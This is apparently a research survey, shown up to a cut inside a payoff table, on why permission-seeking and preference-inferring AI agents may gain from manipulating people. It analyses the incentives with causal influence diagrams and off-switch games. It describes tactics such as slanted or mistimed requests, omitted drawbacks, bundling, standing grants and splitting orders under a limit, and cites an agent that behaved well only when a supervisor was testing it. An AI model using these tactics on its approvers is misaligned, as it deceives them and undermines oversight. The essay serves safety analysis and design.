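# Manipulation incentives of permission-seeking and preference-inferring AI agents

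## Two ways for an agent to learn what it may do, and what counts as manipulation

An AI agent is a program that takes actions for a person, such as paying a bill or answering an email. Its developers cannot specify in advance everything that person would want, so the agent has to learn some of it while it works. Two broad designs allow this. A permission-seeking agent may take certain actions only after a person has approved a request. A preference-inferring agent acts on its own estimate of what a person wants, based on their choices, ratings, clicks or words. Both designs are meant to keep the agent's behaviour close to the person's wishes. But they also make the agent's success depend on the person's decision to approve or on their preferences, so an agent that can influence that decision or those preferences may have a reason to do so.

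A household assistant that can book tradespeople, buy goods and send messages could handle a broken dishwasher in two ways. One version of the assistant finds a replacement for £480, sends a request to the person who controls the household's money (the approver), and waits for an answer before acting. An approval is called a grant, and the approver can widen it into a standing grant, for instance by letting the assistant reorder groceries under £60 without asking again. The other version sends no request. It uses a record of what the household bought, returned, rated and complained about to estimate how the user (the person whose preferences such an agent estimates) weighs price against noise and running costs. It then buys the dishwasher that comes out best on that estimate and treats a later return or complaint as new evidence.

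If the developers score both versions on results, the asking version scores higher when the approver says yes more often, because it then completes more purchases. It can influence the approver through wording, timing and its choice of facts. The inferring version scores higher when the household comes to like things that are easy to find and predict, and months of suggestions may well shift the household's tastes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on cases like this, in which a system manipulates people although its designers never intended it to.

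### Where the designs come from

Research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) has its own version of asking permission. In 2014 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Approval-based training methods later built on this proposal. Unlike the asking version of the household assistant, which needs a person to say yes, Christiano's agent predicts the overseer's considered rating and need not ask anyone.

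Preference inference grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot applying this technique directly could adopt the person's reward function as its own. After watching someone make coffee every morning, it would want coffee for itself, when it should help the person get some. The paper instead proposes a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it from what the human does.

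In their office example, the players make paperclips and staples, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it knew θ, it would do best to make 90 paperclips when θ is above 5/9, 90 staples when θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between, which is worth 50 whatever θ is.

The definition of the game makes θ static, so nothing the robot does can change the human's preferences. This assumption matters because the robot could otherwise gain by changing them. The robot scores 90 points with a human who cares only about paperclips and 50 with an evenly divided human. If it could make the divided human care only about paperclips, and the game scored the result by the new preferences, it would gain 40 points. By the old preferences, its 90 paperclips would be worth 45 points, less than the original 50.

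Preferences change with experience, and a machine might gradually shape them into ones it can satisfy more easily. Russell (2022), one of the founders of the research programme, lists this as an open problem in *If We Succeed*, his summary of the programme. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either tends to cause unwanted influence or is too averse to risk, which suggests that the definition has no simple fix.

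The two designs can overlap. Russell counts permissions as evidence about preferences, alongside choices, commands and inaction, so a yes to the £480 dishwasher can also be evidence of how the household feels about price. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a preference-inferring robot that decides for itself whether to ask. The robot does not know the value of an action to the human. It can take the action, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

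As an invented example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the dishwasher is worth 100 to the household and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 100. Buying straight away is worth 20 on average. Asking first is worth 60 if the approver always answers correctly, because the approver rejects the bad purchases. If the approver answers correctly four times in five, asking is worth 40. If the approver tosses a coin, asking is worth only 10, so the assistant does better to buy without asking. The assistant therefore has reason to ask when it is uncertain and the human's answers track the human's interests, and it benefits from a correct no as much as from a correct yes. An agent scored on completed purchases loses out from every no, including the correct ones.

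### Incentive, ability and behaviour

Calling the household assistant manipulative could mean that it would gain from influencing the approver, that it is able to, or that it does. These claims aren't always true together, and much confusion about manipulative AI comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Carroll and colleagues informally say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the system's reward during training. For a more exact test, an analyst can draw a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of the agent's decisions, the things they affect and the agent's utility. The analyst then checks for a path from a decision to utility that runs through the person. Such a path is part of the set-up, so the analyst can find it before anyone trains a model.

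A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. Training may end too early, the data may contain too few cases in which pressure worked, or the system may learn a passable strategy and never find the more rewarding one. Language models also learn from text that includes plenty of manipulative talk, and they may imitate it even where it brings no reward.

A system whose outputs hardly affect people has little incentive to try to change them, but that incentive often grows when the system can influence them easily. Replacing a product's model with a more persuasive one can therefore turn a negligible incentive into a serious one, even if the rest of the product stays the same. The incentive can also grow with the agent's horizon, which is the number of future steps whose reward it learns to take into account. A recommender system cannot make a person addicted in a single step,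 but a capable one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that behaviour and ability need separate measurement. It reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either read static information cards or discussed the question for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. In one condition the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. The studies counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured how far participants' beliefs moved and whether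 they would then act, for instance by committing money.

The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. An assistant that often flatters and hurries its approver may therefore be less effective than one that rarely does. Part of the mismatch could come from the outcome measure, which counts changes of mind caused by good arguments as well as those caused by tricks. The experimenters also gave the model its goal in the prompt, so their results are evidence about what a model does and can achieve once it has a reason to influence people, but not about which designs would give it that reason.

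### Manipulation and ordinary influence

Almost any system that talks to people influences them, so a definition of manipulation needs more than influence. Carroll and colleagues describe the possible definitions using four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine the four into one definition, and each criterion has difficulties.

Intent separates a pattern from an accident. On their account, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious. A single request sent at eleven at night may be chance. But if the assistant sends expensive requests late and cheap ones at breakfast, and shifts the schedule when the approver's habits shift, the timing is hard to explain without mentioning its effect on the approver. There is no agreed way to measure intent.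 One proposal checks whether the action was at least as good as every alternative according to the agent's own world model and utility function, but neither is easy to inspect in a language model.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If they know about the influence and assent to it, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion; if they know and do not assent, coercion. Recent work relies heavily on this criterion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. Forty reminders in one day, for example, are visible but may still wear an approver down. Carroll and colleagues would presumably classify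 this as coercion, although nagging is not usually called that. The criterion can also be too broad, since hardly anyone understands how a recommender system chooses what to show.

Telling the truth does not rule out manipulation either. Someone who wants to keep a friend from flying can do so by talking about real, recent plane crashes.

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation is always harmful. Carroll and colleagues treat harm as a separate question, because some influence that works through inertia arguably does good. For example, far more people register as organ donors when registration is the default. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, because it undermines a person's capacity to reason. They call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action and ends up worse off. The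 European Union's AI Act, as they describe it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Process harm is the more practical standard for judging a design, because a developer can read an assistant's messages before release but cannot yet see their consequences. Judging outcome harm also requires someone to decide what a household's tastes would have become without the assistant, since tastes drift anyway.

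Some influence is welcome. Suppose the approver is about to agree to the £480 dishwasher, and the assistant adds that the machine is 60 centimetres wide and the gap in the kitchen is 45. The approver says no. The assistant has changed the approver's mind, but hardly anyone would object, because the message was open, accurate and relevant, and the approver can check it with a tape measure. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, draws a similar line. It permits evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Some systems are designed to influence people. Carroll and colleagues mention software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. This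 software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

The assistant lost approval by warning about the kitchen gap, which is part of what makes the warning reassuring. An assistant that gave warnings only when they made approval more likely could send only true and relevant messages and still give the approver a slanted picture. Anthropic lists selective emphasis as one way of creating a false impression. To detect it here, an observer would need to see many of the assistant's messages and know what the assistant stood to gain.

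### The question for a designer

Incentive is the criterion a designer can examine before observing any behaviour. For the same task and person, the choice between the designs therefore depends on which one gives the agent more to gain from changing that person, and on whether a designer can remove that gain.

Holding the task and the person fixed rules out unfair comparisons, such as one between an asking assistant that arranges mortgages and an inferring one that picks music. "Changing the person" covers both a decision that lasts a minute and a taste that lasts for years. Any remedy must still let the assistant affect the approver's decision in some ways, because otherwise it couldn't mention the 45 centimetres.

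Real products mix the two designs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, describes people tailoring AI systems to their own needs, connecting them to their calendars, and granting agents more and more permissions. A household assistant like this would learn tastes from the shopping record, ask about the dishwasher, and buy washing powder under a standing permission. If it began to push one brand, an observer could not easily tell whether the cause was a reward for winning approval or one for satisfying preferences. Treating the designs as pure types is a simplification that lets an analyst trace each cause separately.

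## How to find an incentive with a causal influence diagram

Causal influence diagrams are adapted from influence diagrams, which decision analysts use to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to predict how a machine learning system will behave once it has been trained on an objective. The method assumes only that the system is capable enough to do what serves its objective, and it doesn't require knowing how the system works inside.

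### The parts of a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, such as which posts to show. A utility node stands for a quantity the agent maximises, such as clicks. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum. Every other variable, such as a user's opinion, is a structure node.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before it chooses. No arrow leaves a utility node. The arrows never form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs more than one node, such as one for the user's opinions before reading the posts and one for their opinions afterwards.

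The graph contains no numbers. To turn it into a full model, the analyst gives every node except the decision a function that sets the node's value from the nodes that point to it and some random noise. Many models can share one graph, because the same nodes can be given different functions. The decision gets its function only when the agent adopts a policy, a rule that picks an action for each thing the agent might observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

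### The procedure

The search for incentives takes four steps.

1. List the agent's decision, its utility and the variables that the decision might affect, including the beliefs, moods and habits of the people involved.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another.
3. Follow the arrows forward from the decision, and mark every variable on a route that reaches the utility.
4. Ask of each marked variable whether anyone wants the agent to influence it.

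The utility node has to represent what the training process rewards. If the training code counts clicks but the developer labels the node "user satisfaction", the diagram describes a different system from the one being trained.

In the last step, someone has to judge whether an influence is welcome, because the graph does not show this. For example, software that teaches maths and a feed that makes people angry both have a path through a person's state of mind. Finer nodes make the judgement easier. If a single "opinion" node covers both what a user has learned from accurate posts and how angry the user is, the analyst can split it in two, then accept one influence and object to the other.

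### A recommender that learns to change its users

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is an algorithm that picks a series of posts for a user and is scored on clicks. Its designers want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests rather than polarising posts that make the user click more predictably.

The diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions shape a model of those opinions, and the algorithm observes this model before it picks the posts. The posts affect clicks directly, because some posts suit the user better than others. They also affect clicks indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions. These influenced opinions also depend on the original ones.

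Two paths lead from the decision to the utility: posts → clicks, and posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The analyst therefore marks clicks and influenced opinions. The designers want the algorithm to earn clicks with suitable posts, so only the mark on influenced opinions indicates a possible problem. Emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the algorithm can raise its click rate by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

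The path also shows where a designer could intervene. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that the incentive depends on two arrows, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to clicks. Designers can do little about the first, since posts will affect what people think, but they can change the objective, for example by rewarding the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions.

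Sometimes a designer can cut either arrow. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that answers questions about the future and is rewarded for being right. People read its answers and act on them, so it can gain by making self-fulfilling forecasts. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and cause the bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong's solution is to toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets zero reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded for accuracy. The system's answers can therefore influence the world only when it has nothing to gain.

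### The exact definition

The marks in the third step stand for what Everitt and colleagues call instrumental control incentives. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can change its utility through its effect on X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing only the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

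The formal version compares two averages. Let c be what the agent has observed and U its utility. Let U_X(d) be the utility that would result if the agent followed its policy but X took the value it would have had under another decision, d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some c and d give

E[U_X(d) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

U_X(d) is the utility that would have resulted if X had taken the value it would have had under d, with everything else as before. This is a nested counterfactual because the value of X is itself hypothetical.

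As an invented example, suppose political posts leave a user agitated and apolitical posts leave the user calm. An agitated user clicks on 30 of every 100 political posts, while a calm user clicks on 10 of every 100 political posts or 20 of every 100 apolitical ones. Political posts are the best choice, with 30 clicks against 20. If the user still saw political posts but had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, clicks would fall from 30 to 10, so there is an incentive on the user's opinions.

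In this case the effect on opinions is also the reason for the choice. If the user stayed calm whatever the algorithm showed, apolitical posts would score higher, 20 to 10. Everitt and colleagues mention a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which is whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no effect on the variable. This test leads to the same condition on the graph.

An incentive can exist even when the best policy leaves the person alone. Suppose instead that an agitated user clicks on only 15 of every 100 political posts but on 25 of every 100 apolitical ones. The best choice is then to show apolitical posts, which earn 20 clicks per 100 and keep the user calm. The same posts would earn 25 from an agitated user, so the two averages still differ. The algorithm doesn't agitate anyone because its only way of doing so would lose too many clicks. If it had a way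 that lost fewer clicks, its best policy could change.

### Why following the arrows works

Designers rarely have the numbers needed to check the formula, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph is enough to tell whether an incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. X can itself be the utility node, so clicks also meet this condition.

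The criterion is sound, meaning that there is no incentive without a path. If the path is missing, either the decision cannot affect X, so X has the same value under every decision, or X cannot affect the utility. Either way, giving X the value it would have had under d does not change the utility, so the two averages are equal.

The rule is also complete: if a graph has a path from the decision through a variable X to the utility, at least one model with that graph has an incentive on X. To prove this, let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under 0, the variables after it copy that 0 and the utility drops from 1 to 0. Therefore, no other rule that uses only the graph can correctly rule out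 an incentive for more variables.

A missing path therefore rules an incentive out, if the diagram is right, while a path only shows that one is possible.

### Variables the agent would like to control but cannot

An older concept, value of control, applies even to variables the agent cannot influence. The decision analysts Shachter and Heckerman describe it as the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable. X has positive value of control if the agent's best expected utility rises when it can choose the function that sets X as well as its own policy. The graph must contain a directed path from X to the utility after the analyst deletes the arrows from any observations that an optimal policy can ignore, but it need not contain one from the decision to X.

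Carey and colleagues argue that value of control overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. Their example is a chess program that would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. In the recommender diagram, all four variables other than the decision have value of control, but only two have an instrumental control incentive.

| Variable | Can the posts change it? | Can it change clicks? | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
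|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | No | Yes, through the choice of posts | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | It is the utility | Yes | Yes |

When a diagram might be missing an arrow, value of control still shows which variables an agent would exploit if it found a way to reach them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Super Mario World, where a player can make the game run arbitrary code by entering the right sequence of moves. A game-playing agent could in principle use this trick to rewrite its own score. The recommender's model of opinions could become reachable in a more ordinary way. If the system updates the model from each day's clicks, there is a path from today's posts through tomorrow's model to tomorrow's clicks.

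Side effects need a separate check. An optimal policy may reliably change a variable that has no path to the utility, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes this case. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the term "impact incentive" for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether as a means to utility or as a side effect. The recommender with the changed objective no longer gains from changing opinions, but it may still change them. The arrow from posts to opinions is still there, as a discussion of that example under *Counterfactual control incentives* notes.

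### What the diagram leaves out

The criterion gives only a yes or a no, so comparing the strength of two incentives requires other measures. A recommender that could gain one click a year by agitating its users has the same diagram as one that could double its clicks. Some paths also carry no incentive. For instance, agitation might make some users click more and others click less by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. Everitt and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, citing a 1995 theorem by Christopher Meek on the related question of statistical dependence, which shows that where a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, they do so under almost all probability distributions.

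A wrong arrow is a more serious problem, and data may not reveal it. Suppose political posts always agitate users, apolitical posts never do, and agitated users click more. The data would look the same if the posts alone drove the clicks and agitation were a by-product. The agent has an incentive to influence users' moods only if mood affects clicks, and testing that would require changing moods by some means other than the posts and observing the clicks. Everitt and colleagues reply that many arrows follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, but much less so of arrows into or out of a person's mental state. A designer who is unsure can draw several plausible diagrams and check each one.

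Even a correct diagram can mislead if one variable acts as a proxy for another. Suppose the designers replace actual clicks with predicted clicks, but fit the prediction to users whom earlier posts had already agitated. The prediction then includes the effect of the agitation, so the algorithm may pick the same posts as before even though the diagram has no path through the user's opinions. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice when such proxies exist.

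The theorem also covers only one decision, while a household assistant makes hundreds. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways around this. An analyst can take one decision, such as this morning's suggestion of a coffee brand, and assume that a fixed policy makes all the later ones. The diagram then contains the path if the suggestion changes the household's taste and that taste affects the scores of later purchases. But real policies adapt, so the assumption may be false. The analyst can instead treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision. This works only with a single agent, and it no longer shows which of the assistant's actions the incentive applies to.

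The single-decision criterion can also miss an incentive when another part of the system adapts. Some reinforcement learning systems contain an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path to that score runs through the state of the world, so the criterion finds no incentive for the actor to control the world. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, which does depend on the state of the world, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world. An assistant that gets its reward from a learned model of user ratings could similarly behave as if it were trying to control its users, if the model keeps learning from new ratings. Everitt and colleagues suggest using the criterion only when no other part of the system adapts to the change under study.

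### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

These results all concern optimal policies, and real systems are not optimal. Everitt and colleagues accept that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but they defend it as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent, and so as a clue to what an agent is striving for.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, raises the deeper objection that a trained network may not be trying to get reward at all. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for picking up rubbish. The reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, such as those for recognising rubbish, seeking it out and putting it away. Turner describes this by saying that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and thinks it is usually wrong to treat the reward as information for the robot about how good it is to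 have the rubbish put away.

Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that reward is not best understood as a kind of utility function. The second conclusion matters for the diagrams because they put the reward in the utility node. If clicks aren't the trained recommender's goal, a path from opinions to clicks seems to reveal nothing about what it will do.

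The path in the diagram describes what training reinforces. Carey and colleagues present incentive analysis as a way to find training regimes that are likely to produce models with desirable properties, and this doesn't require the finished model to want anything. Suppose that during training the recommender shows some agitating posts, and clicks rise over the period that counts towards its reward. Training then strengthens the computations that selected those posts. The network may become a system that agitates people even if it has no concept of a click or an opinion. Turner describes this mechanism, and the diagram shows where it could lead.

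This reply succeeds, but it weakens the conclusion the theorem seemed to support. An optimal policy uses every means of influence that increases utility, whereas training can reinforce only behavior the system tries. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far training rewarded manipulation in a given system.

Turner's distinction also affects how well a remedy works. If an agent compares plans and chooses the one that scores best on an explicit objective, removing clicks from that objective immediately removes its reason to agitate users. A network that has only learned a habit of showing agitating posts will keep showing them, even to users who click less when agitated, until further training weakens the habit. The designers need to cut the path before training such a network, or retrain it afterwards.

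## What a permission-seeking agent gains by influencing the approver

The payment software prevents the asking version of the household assistant from paying for anything until the approver says yes. This stops purchases that nobody agreed to, but it also makes the assistant's score depend on the approver's answer to a message that the assistant writes.

### The permission diagram

In the causal influence diagram for this design, the decision node is the request: which facts the assistant includes, how it words them and when it sends them. The request affects what the approver believes about the purchase. The belief affects whether the approver gives a grant, the grant determines whether the assistant buys, and the purchase affects the assistant's utility:

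request → approver's belief → grant → action → utility

The facts about the dishwasher form another node. The assistant looks them up before it writes, and the approver may learn some of them independently, for instance by measuring the gap in the kitchen. The scoring determines whether the facts also have an arrow into the utility node. If the developers count completed purchases, there is no such arrow, because a dishwasher that doesn't fit earns the assistant the same score as one that does.

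Belief and grant both lie on the path from the decision to the utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on each under Everitt and colleagues' criterion.

Designers could look for an arrow to cut in the recommender example, but a system that asks for permission needs every arrow from the request to the action. If the request didn't affect the approver's belief, the approver would learn nothing from reading it. If the belief didn't affect the grant, the answer would be arbitrary, and if the grant didn't affect the action, the agent could act without permission. Designers can still change what a request may contain or what the utility counts.

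*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a similar diagram for an agent that a person may want to shut down. The agent makes one decision before the person gives an instruction and another afterwards. The first can influence the instruction, and the second can obey or ignore it. Payment software that blocks unapproved purchases stops the agent from ignoring a refusal, but not from influencing the person's answer. If the approval gate is only an instruction to the agent, designers need to address both decisions.

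### The gain from a slanted request

Let G be the assistant's utility if the approver grants the request, R its utility if the approver refuses, and p the probability of a grant. R need not be zero, because after a refusal the assistant might still arrange a repair. The expected utility of sending the request is

pG + (1 − p)R = R + p(G − R).

A slanted request changes p. Its gain over an honest one is therefore

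(p with slant − p without slant) × (G − R) − cost.

The cost includes any extra effort and the expected loss if the approver notices the slant and trusts the assistant less afterwards.

Suppose a grant is worth 10 to the assistant and a refusal 2, and slanting the request raises the probability of a grant from 0.6 to 0.8. The honest request is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and the slanted one 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, a gain of 1.6 before any losses from slanting. If the approver catches one slanted request in ten, each discovery has to reduce the assistant's payoff by more than 16 for the honest request to be worth more.

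The formula also gives the loss from an honest warning. If telling the approver about the 45-centimetre gap cuts the probability of a grant from 0.6 to 0.1, an assistant scored on completed purchases loses 0.5 × 8 = 4 by mentioning it. With these numbers, it gains more by leaving out bad news than by embellishing good news.

Even if slanting carries no penalty, the agent gains nothing from it if the slant doesn't change the probability of a grant, perhaps because the approver checks every important fact elsewhere. The agent also gains nothing if G and R are equal, which is the aim of methods that make an agent indifferent to refusal. The change in probability depends on the approver and on how persuasive the agent is, while the difference between G and R depends on the objective the developers choose. If they compensate the agent too much for refusals, R exceeds G and the agent gains by provoking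 a refusal.

### Forms the pressure can take

The assistant can most directly raise the probability of approval through what it says in a single request. It can describe the purchase in flattering words, call it urgent, or leave out a drawback. Carey and Everitt regard threats, deception and withheld information as the main ways a powerful agent might manipulate a person to avoid shutdown. Omission is especially hard to police because every request leaves something out, and an approver who wanted to know everything would gain little by delegating the shopping.

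Timing affects how carefully the approver reads. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners with a follow-up survey, found that people's scrutiny of an agent varies with the perceived risk of the task, their trust in the agent, and everyday limits such as tiredness and lack of time. An agent that can choose when to ask can exploit all of these without saying anything false.

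An agent can win approval for something the approver would refuse by bundling it with something the approver wants. Suppose the household values the dishwasher at 30 more than its price and an extended warranty at 10 less than its price. If the assistant asks about each separately, a sensible approver buys the dishwasher and declines the warranty. If it offers only the two together, the package is worth 20 more than its price, and the same approver accepts it. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A well-informed person might still let it continue, because the benefit outweighs the harm.

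A request for a standing grant can be worth far more than a request for one purchase. Suppose the assistant makes 50 small requests a year, the approver grants nine in ten, and each refusal lowers the assistant's payoff by 8. A standing grant would raise its payoff by 50 × 0.1 × 8 = 40 a year, all of it from purchases the approver would have refused. Raising the probability of getting the grant from 0.6 to 0.8 is then worth 8, five times the gain from slanting the dishwasher request.

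An agent can also influence the approver gradually, over many requests. A long run of easy, sensible requests can teach an approver to say yes without reading. This is a problem for designers because a trustworthy assistant would produce much the same run. An agent can also arrange things so that refusal would hurt the person. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent that makes itself indispensable can avoid shutdown even when the person understands the situation perfectly and the agent would obey a shutdown instruction. Their definition of a controllable agent therefore includes "caution", which requires that shutting the agent down would not leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline. Both strategies benefit the agent only if its planning horizon includes the later requests.

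Finally, the agent can avoid asking. If grocery orders under £60 need no approval, the agent may split a large order into several small ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and that boundaries stay in place when the agent changes its plan. Several small orders could each stay within the spending limit and still not be what the user asked for.

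A small experiment by Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, shows some of these pressures arising from training alone. Their agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and in either case it could exploit a flaw in the scoring for an extra point. The real task paid more. Before allowing a real run, an automated supervisor tested the agent in simulation, and it aborted the run with a penalty if the agent exploited the flaw there. The researchers trained each of four learning algorithms 100 times, and each algorithm reached the same policy every time:

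- An evolution strategy, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward, behaved properly in the simulated test and exploited the flaw in the real task.
- One version of the algorithm Sarsa chose the simulated task, where there was no supervision.
- Q-learning and another version of Sarsa ignored the supervisor, kept trying to exploit the flaw in the real task, and kept getting caught.

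The evolution strategy changed what the supervisor saw, while the first version of Sarsa went where the gate did not apply. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's behaviour depends on its learning algorithm. The formula describes what an agent gains if it maximises total reward, but some algorithms learn as though the gate were not there. Because the supervisor was a fixed rule, the experiment does not measure how easily people give in.

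### When the agent wants what the person wants

So far, the assistant has gained the same from approval whether the purchase was good or bad for the household. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's objective is the human's utility, but the robot is unsure what that utility is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. Both receive U, a value that only the human knows, if the action goes ahead, and 0 otherwise.

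The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows good actions and stops bad ones, so Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the values in the earlier example of the uncertain dishwasher purchase are divided by ten, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking is then worth 2, and honestly asking an informed person is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat every way of preventing the human from stopping the robot as the same move. A manufactured yes has the same effect, because the robot would get it whatever the action was worth, so it is also worth 2. Manipulating the approver therefore leaves the robot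 4 worse off than asking honestly.

The loss follows from the formula for slanted requests. When the action is good, the approver would have said yes anyway, so pressure adds nothing. When the action is bad, which happens 40% of the time, a grant is worth −10 and a refusal 0, so raising the probability of a grant from 0 to 1 loses 10. The gate is the same as before, so the change from a gain to a loss comes from the new objective.

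This protection depends on the approver's judgement. If the approver gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, an honest question is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.4, asking is worth 2, the same as acting alone. Above that rate, the robot does better by acting alone. If a gate requires it to get permission, influencing the approver to say yes is still worth 2, while at e = 0.5 an honest question is worth only 1. An assistant that aimed only at the household's good would then have a reason to talk a confused approver into the purchase, and the gate would not prevent this because it blocks only purchases made without permission.

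A constant error rate is a crude assumption, since people probably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes grow, and a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They find that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's answers respond to the stakes. The second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. Their example of a case where deferring is wrong is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool: the car knows what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to press a red button. *A Game-Theoretic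 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and the human's errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

The robot acts on its estimate of the approver's error rate, which may be wrong. In the example above, if the approver errs one time in ten, asking is worth 5. A robot that believes the rate is one in two will act alone and get 2, and it won't receive the answers that could have corrected its belief. Carey and Everitt see this as a general weakness of agents that learn and pursue a person's preferences, because an agent that starts with a sufficiently inaccurate belief may ignore the instructions meant to correct it.

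### When the agent and the approver know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. But a household assistant will often know more than the approver about the product and less about the household. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases, while still assuming that the human is rational and shares the agent's objective.

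In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
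| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

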